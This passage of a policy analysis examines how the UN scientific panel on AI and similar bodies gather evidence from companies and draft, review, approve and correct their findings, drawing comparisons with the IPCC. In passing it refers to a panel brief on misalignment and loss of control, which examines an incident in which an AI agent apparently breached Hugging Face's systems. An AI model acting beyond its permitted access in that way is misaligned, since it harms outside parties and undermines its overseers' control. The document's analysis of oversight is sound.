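The US Congress could override both state laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed. Because the state laws may not last, an assessment body shouldn't make its methods depend on them, and it should save copies of everything companies publish under them while they are in force.

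### Secrets, security and competition law

Companies have three legitimate reasons to hold back, and each one calls for a different remedy.

Trade secret law protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that sent its training methods to 40 scientists without a confidentiality agreement could lose that protection. Sharing secrets with the UN Panel is especially risky. Google DeepMind and Meta each have an employee on it, so OpenAI would be showing its secrets to rivals. The UN is also immune from lawsuits in national courts, so a company would have little recourse after a leak. To keep secrets from rivals, the panel could have two or three members without company ties read confidential material and report to the others in general terms. Its review rules would have to specify how much weight the others can give to evidence they haven't seen.

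Security is a good reason to withhold how a dangerous capability works, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that it exists. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, a panel needs to know how reliably it can do so and what help the person needed. Companies can usually supply this information without revealing the instructions, which the panel has no use for.

Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other. It doesn't stop a company from sending test results to a scientific body, although company lawyers may still be nervous. The risk arises when the body brings several developers together and they learn one another's release dates or agree to delay a product. The body could avoid most of this risk by taking submissions separately and publishing sensitive figures only in combined or delayed form.

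Companies have some reason to contribute evidence, because an assessment that described safety methods in detail would help them as well as governments. Cotra says that competitors find it very hard, socially and legally, to share details privately, so their researchers mainly follow each other's safety work through published reports.

### What the UN Panel can get without powers

The UN Panel can't compel companies to provide evidence. The General Assembly gave it no power to inspect, summon or fine anyone, and an Assembly resolution wouldn't bind a private company in any case. The panel can ask companies for evidence and ask governments to share what they hold, as far as their confidentiality rules allow.

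Its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, is a good test of how much evidence such a body can get. By the time it appeared in September 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face had each published an account of the breach it examines, and METR had published an investigation on 26 August. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) links to all three. An outside body could therefore compare the developer's account with that of the company it had harmed, and both with an investigator's. Cotra says METR didn't share its prompts or code, but a careful reader can interpret its findings about as well as she can.

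That is unusually good evidence, and the panel got it largely because the incident had an outside victim. Hugging Face had its own records and reasons to publish them. When a model misbehaves only inside its developer's systems, nobody else has a log, and an outside body may never hear of the incident. A body without powers to compel evidence will tend to study incidents that others have already documented, which may not be the most important ones.

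Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticize the choice of incident in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They ask why the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took up this case before all others, and object that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model. The panel did say in its press release that the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. But it should still explain why it chose this case first, and that the case had the best evidence would be a respectable reason if the panel gave it.

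The brief also contains a good argument for wider access. 尚 (2026), in *联合国人工智能小组评估美国智能体“越界”事件*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that the panel found no single institution or country sees enough incidents to recognise every new pattern of risk. OpenAI knows about its own incidents and California will know about some of those reported there, but nobody is assembling the whole set. A UN body is well placed to do this because it regulates no one and every country can send it reports. Governments would need to agree on a common form that records the date, the type of system, the harm and the number of similar runs in which nothing went wrong.

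Until governments agree on that, the panel can send every frontier company the same short request each year. It could ask for a list of all safety tests planned and run, the results, the number of serious incidents, and a reason for anything withheld. Some companies will refuse, and others will send a link to their website. The panel should publish a table showing which companies answered which questions. A company that left most questions unanswered would then have to explain why to its customers and to governments, which is about as much pressure as a body without legal powers can apply.

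## Drafting, reviewing and approving the findings

Once an assessment body has its evidence, its members have to agree on what to write. They choose the topics, decide which studies count, write drafts, read objections and settle disagreements. A company or government that had no influence over the membership or the budget can still try to influence the findings at each of these steps, and a change to one word is harder to trace than a donation.

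### How the UN Panel wrote its first report

The 40 members began by choosing seven themes that they considered most pressing for policy, as Yoshua Bengio told the General Assembly in June 2026, according to the UN transcript. Each theme got a working group:

1. Advances in the science of AI
2. Uses in science, health, education and agriculture
3. Economic effects
4. Security, systems and the environment
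5. Human rights, information and democracy
6. Culture, individual autonomy and child safety
7. Management, capacity building and reliability

Members ranked the groups and chose where they could contribute most. In each group, a volunteer facilitator kept the work on schedule, circulated drafts and raised problems at a weekly plenary of the whole panel. Bengio said facilitators had no additional say in the discussions. The members agreed unanimously that anyone could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. An economist could therefore catch a weak claim about jobs in the security chapter, though members who already had two or three meetings a week probably didn't read everything closely.

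In April the panel met in Madrid for three days to work out the structure of the report and form the editorial group for urgent decisions, which had at least one volunteer from each working group. On 1 July, the day of publication, Maria Ressa told reporters that the members had written the report "in about a month and a half", according to a United Nations transcript. By then the panel had also held more than 60 virtual meetings.

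Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains in the report that they answered to the panel on content and language and to the university on administrative matters. In June, the British delegate had asked how members and non-members divided the drafting and whether the panel would publish its methodology. Ressa replied that the drafting was collective, but neither co-chair answered the question about publication.

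Outsiders know least about how the panel searched for evidence. The reference list has 386 entries, but some works appear more than once. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report appears twice and an OECD study of schools three times. In describing its process, the panel does not explain how members looked for studies, which languages they searched in, or how they treated company blog posts. Uganda's delegate asked how the panel would bring in African data and expertise, and Ethiopia's asked what methodological gaps it had encountered. A two-page search protocol would answer much of both questions.

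It might also have prevented at least one overstatement. The panel writes that AI developers are reportedly "using AI to generate 75% of their new code", but its source is a blog post by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, about Google's own progress.

### What the panel means by consensus

In its disclaimer, the panel describes the report as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point contained in this document". Tucker and colleagues, the Umeå critics, quote this as "no member endorses every point", which is a stronger claim because the panel's wording allows that some members agreed with all of it. The members then affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

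Bengio told the Assembly that in Madrid the members had discussed what would happen if one of them objected strongly enough to hold up the whole report. They decided that everyone would get time at the end to read the full text and sign off on it. Anyone who disagreed could not veto the majority's view but could have the disagreement stated at the end of the report, an option nobody used.

The lack of formal dissent is only weak evidence of agreement. Members got the chance to formally object at the end of months of negotiation, shortly before a fixed publication date. A member with doubts about two sentences would probably have let them pass. Bengio also said that seeking consensus sometimes meant writing about things on which there was "a sufficient majority", but he gave no number, so it could be 21 members or 35.

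Ressa again told reporters that the report was the floor of the panel's concern, not the ceiling, and called it "the minimum we all agree on". But the panel would not have needed the disclaimer if all 40 members had agreed on everything.

The term "floor" also doesn't fit her own explanation that scientists who must agree move toward a middle view. Suppose 10 members think a risk is small, 20 think it is moderate and 10 think it is grave. A text that calls the risk moderate is a floor only for the last 10, while the first 10 have signed something more alarming than they believe. A government reading the report can't tell how many members held each view.

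This is the smoothing over that Tucker and colleagues object to. Ressa had told the Assembly that any member could register an objection to a formulation and that "dissent stays visible". Other members may have seen the dissent, but readers of the report can't.

The panel does list seven areas in which it could not draw confident conclusions, but these are gaps in the evidence rather than disagreements about what the evidence means. Its treatment of jobs comes closer to such a disagreement. The panel reports a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, and almost no effect in Danish data. It takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the studies also used different methods and covered different periods, which could explain some of the difference.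 If any member preferred that explanation, the panel should have recorded it here.

### Who reviews the drafts

The panel describes its preliminary report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, and Bengio said the panel might set up a mechanism for this. Outsiders therefore mostly get to comment after publication. That was a reasonable choice given the short deadline, but the panel has had more time for the annual report due in 2027.

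Experts comment on the IPCC's first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second, before governments meet to approve the summary. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors dealt with 78,007 comments, or about 333 each. The authors must answer every comment in writing, review editors check that they have done so, and the IPCC publishes the comments and replies.

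An unpaid panel of 40 could not do this every year. It could ask two or three outside scientists to review each section in full, and give everyone else three weeks to report factual errors. It could also decline comments on style, which take up a lot of authors' time.

The International AI Safety Report has a lighter system, in which companies and the government nominees who advise the chair comment on drafts. The January 2025 edition thanked reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and from civil society. None of these reviewers has a vote. This is a good way to get corrections from companies without negotiating with them, but a list of reviewers doesn't tell readers what each company asked for.

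### When governments approve every line

IPCC authors attend the sessions where governments approve the summary, and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. They have much less power to stop governments from deleting text.

In 1995, this process slightly weakened the IPCC's finding that humans influence the climate. The draft called the human influence "appreciable", but Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected, and the final text called it "discernible". One participant recalled that delegates considered 28 different words before the IPCC's chair, Bert Bolin, suggested that one.

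A session in Berlin in April 2014 did more damage. Governments were approving the summary of a report on cutting emissions, and some objected to figures that grouped countries by income and showed whose emissions were growing. The figures were removed from the summary. In an open letter, Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote that governments would approve his section only after deleting almost 75% of its text, and that in some cases one or two delegations could get a sentence removed. The full chapters kept the material, but most ministers read only the summary.

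The UN Panel's report contains several sentences that governments might have cut or weakened in a line-by-line approval session. According to one, the United States has 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Either government could have pressed for "a small number of countries" instead. Bengio told reporters that people who had seen the wrangling over IPCC summaries had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. He said "the truth gets distorted" when facts and preferences mix.

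Footnotes of dissent, as in the Oxford proposal, let governments object without changing the text. Morse and colleagues compare them to the reservations that states make when they join a treaty. If a government disputed the figures on computing power, the sentence would stay, and a footnote would name the government and give its reason, for instance that the estimate leaves out undisclosed clusters. Readers could then weigh the objection, which might be valid.

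If states can record their disagreement in footnotes, one could abuse this by adding a footnote to every page. The body could limit each footnote to 100 words, require it to cite evidence, and let the experts reply in a sentence. The IPCC already has a rule for recording differing views when governments can't reach consensus. But a delegation has little reason to settle for a footnote if it can hold up the whole summary.

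| Body | Who comments on drafts | Role of companies | Who decides | Where disagreement appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | Members, with outside consultation planned | Four members work for large US technology firms | Members, by "broad consensus" | End of the report, if a member asks |
| IPCC | Registered experts and governments | Employees can be authors or reviewers | Authors for the chapters, governments for the summary | In the text, or on record at a government's request |
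| International AI Safety Report | Government nominees and outside reviewers | Some review drafts | Chair | In the text, if differences persist |
| Oxford proposal | States, an industry council and a civil-society council | Comment through their council | Experts, unless two-thirds of the states amend the text | Signed footnotes |

### Making pressure visible

Ressa told the Assembly that members raise any concern about undue influence and are "very transparent about it among the panel". People outside the panel have to trust that this is true, though three kinds of written record would let them check some of it.

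Confidence language is a fixed set of terms for how sure authors are of a finding. IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among sources as low, medium or high. They combine these ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. When a finding has a probability, they use a second scale, on which "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

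The UN Panel has no such scale, and its wording varies. In the executive summary, progress in AI is "in some areas accelerating". In the first chapter, measurements "show accelerating AI capabilities". In the chapter on AI science, progress is "potentially accelerating". Ressa told reporters that the pace "is accelerating". It is unclear whether these are different findings or the same one, and a reader who wants to play the trend down or up can find a suitable quotation.

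A scale also makes it harder to weaken a finding quietly. If a company persuades the authors to replace "monitoring often fails" with "monitoring may fail", the change looks like a matter of style. If the authors have to lower their confidence from high to medium, they must explain whether the evidence or the agreement has changed. However, the terms need numbers next to them. David Budescu and colleagues surveyed people in 24 countries in 2014 and found that they took the IPCC's probability words to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped.

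Minority statements show who disagreed and why. The interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in May 2024, included one from Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He thought the wording made severe risks seem closer than the evidence suggested, but he supported publication. His one-paragraph note did not harm the report.

Signed dissents help readers judge members' motives. Readers may want to know, for example, if the only members who dissent from a finding about closed models work for companies that sell them, or if the only members who dissent from a finding about a country are its nationals. But some members live under governments that punish critics, and for them signing a dissent could be dangerous, as could refusing to sign one. The panel could let members dissent anonymously and publish only the number who did. Readers would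 learn less about motives, but the panel would hear from members who would otherwise keep quiet.

Published replies to reviewers show what each company or state asked for and whether it succeeded. They also protect authors. After the 1995 session, Benjamin Santer, the lead author of the chapter on human influence, revised it in response to comments. The Global Climate Coalition, the industry group active at the session, accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing", and the physicist Frederick Seitz attacked the changes in the *Wall Street Journal*. The IPCC said the revisions followed its rules, but ordinary readers couldn't check the accusation because the comments and replies had not been published.

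Because a record of written comments leaves out phone calls, members could also log any contact with a company or government about the wording of a draft, including contact with their own employers. The secretariat could publish the log with the report.

### Tracing one sentence to its sources

The UN Panel's executive summary cites "one study" for the claim that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The sentence has no reference, so a reader who wants to check the claim has to find out which study the Panel used.

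A chart later in the report gives two doubling times for the length of task AI models can complete, 6.6 months and, since October 2024, 4.6 months. The panel adapted the chart from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The measurements come from METR, which gives models a set of programming and research tasks, times skilled people on the same kinds of task, and estimates the length of task that each model completes half the time.

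"Four to seven months" seems to combine an older rate with a newer one, rather than give a margin of error. If the length doubles every seven months, it grows about 3.3-fold in a year and 11-fold in two, compared with eightfold and 64-fold if it doubles every four months. The lower figure may come from METR's reported rates of about four months for newer models, since 4.6 would round to five.

METR runs on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It can test many models through ordinary commercial access, but OpenAI and Anthropic have also given it early access to some models and free computing credits. The conditions have varied, and for METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication.

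The tasks are self-contained and most are scored automatically, so the trend may not hold for work that depends on colleagues or has unclear instructions. METR also has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models, so its estimates for them are uncertain. In February 2026 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 14.5 hours half the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours.

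Tucker and colleagues offer METR's doubling time as an example of evidence from developers or groups close to them. METR has ties to developers, but it is not one, and it chooses its own tasks. Tucker and colleagues also call the doubling time a forecast, but it describes past results. The panel makes its forecast in the next sentence, where it says that if the trend continues, agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks.

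A provenance rule would require the panel to state who produced the evidence, with whose money and under what access conditions. The finding might then read as follows, with confidence levels that are only illustrations:

METR, a donor-funded non-profit, measured the length of software tasks that leading AI models complete in half of their attempts. Epoch AI found that this length doubled about every 6.6 months until October 2024 and every 4.6 months since (medium confidence in the change of pace). Some developers gave METR early access and computing credits. The tasks were self-contained, and the trend may not apply to other work (low confidence).

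This is more than twice as long as the original. The executive summary could include the first two sentences and put the rest in a note. Some of the detail will get lost anyway. On the day of publication, Bengio told reporters that technical progress had been "doubling every few months according to some metrics", without mentioning software tasks.

The rule would affect other findings too. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, one of the tests the panel uses to show progress, and has access to most of its questions and answers. Readers should know this when they compare the scores of OpenAI's models with those of its rivals. The reference list also includes a trade-press article about the diagnostic accuracy of a health assistant that runs on GigaChat, a model from Sberbank. Sberbank employs Andrei Neznamov, a member of the panel. There is no sign that he proposed the source, but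 the panel could settle the question by recording which members drafted each passage.

### Disputes over the definition and the priorities

Salvaggio argues that the panel's definition of AI hides the people who build the systems, based on a comparison of four definitions. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with varying autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The EU's AI Act restored "designed to operate" in 2024, but the UN Panel left it out again, along with any mention of objectives. Salvaggio also objects that the panel uses "experience" and "data" interchangeably, which makes software sound like a person. He adds that warnings about existential risk are free advertising for companies.

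The comparison is useful, though the OECD had a good reason for part of the change. A trained model can pursue objectives that nobody wrote down, and the OECD wanted its definition to cover such systems. The point about advertising is weak, because a warning can help a company's marketing and still be true. But the panel could easily fix Salvaggio's main complaint by describing AI systems as machine systems that people design and train, which would be just as accurate.

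Bengio seems to agree with the substance. On 1 July, two weeks before Salvaggio's article, he told reporters that the technology was "developed by humans under societal rules and incentives" and that societies could steer it. The panel also acknowledges developers' role in the report's section on concentration, where it writes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. An outside reviewer could have pointed out the mismatch between that section and the definition. When a body departs from a definition already in law, it should explain why.

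The complaint by Tucker and colleagues that the panel favours frontier AI and catastrophic risk is harder to judge. Only two of the eight sections in the main chapter on evidence, those on measuring capabilities and on AI agents, deal mainly with frontier AI. The others cover market concentration, unequal inputs and outcomes, the AI divide, the conditions for useful AI, information integrity and human rights. By this rough count the critics overstate their case, although section counts do not measure emphasis.

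The panel's report is inconsistent about existing governance instruments, another subject of complaint. It calls them fragmented and insufficient, but it also says that "most instruments needed already exist" and that the open question is how to apply them. This is a drafting problem, because both sides can quote the report in their favour.

The panel describes its subjects as "some of the most pressing ones" but, as critics point out, does not explain how it ranked them. Governments would not have agreed on a method. At the June session, India wanted equal attention to opportunities, Poland and Latvia asked which risks were most acute, and Russia wanted the work to focus on the interests of the "global majority". Bengio answered the question about risks by saying that, in his own opinion, people underrate how far the technology might go.

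The choice of thematic briefs is another example. In its July report the panel named the environment, child safety and governance instruments as likely subjects, but its first brief covered the Hugging Face breach instead. The panel had reserved the right to respond to events, and this was a serious one. But it could publish its list of planned subjects, noting how many people each one affects, how severe the harm is and when governments have to decide. When an event lowers a subject's priority, the panel could say so.

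### Statements and corrections after publication

All 40 members could sign off on the report, but the co-chairs also speak for it in public. Ressa told reporters that its strongest claim was about the need to move from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. This is close to a recommendation, and she had told the same briefing that the panel makes none. At another point she made clear that she was not speaking as a chair, which is good practice.

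Press releases need similar care. In its brief on the breach, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI separated what had happened from what might happen with more capable agents, and did not predict a severe loss of control. But in the accompanying release, it announced that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". More people will read that line than the brief, so the editorial group could check each release against the text the members approved.

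Mistakes will still get through. The IPCC's best-known one was in its 2007 chapter on Asia, which put the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 at "very high". The claim was based on a report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage, and the Japanese government had asked how certain the claim was, but it was published anyway. The IPCC expressed regret in January 2010. An outside review later that year found that the authors had not adequately considered some of the comments, and the IPCC then adopted a procedure for reporting and correcting errors.

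The UN Panel has promised to update its findings during the year, but it could replace a mistake in an update without acknowledging it. A public log, in which the word "unilateral" could be the first entry, would give the date of each correction, the old and new wording, the reason, and the name of whoever reported the error.
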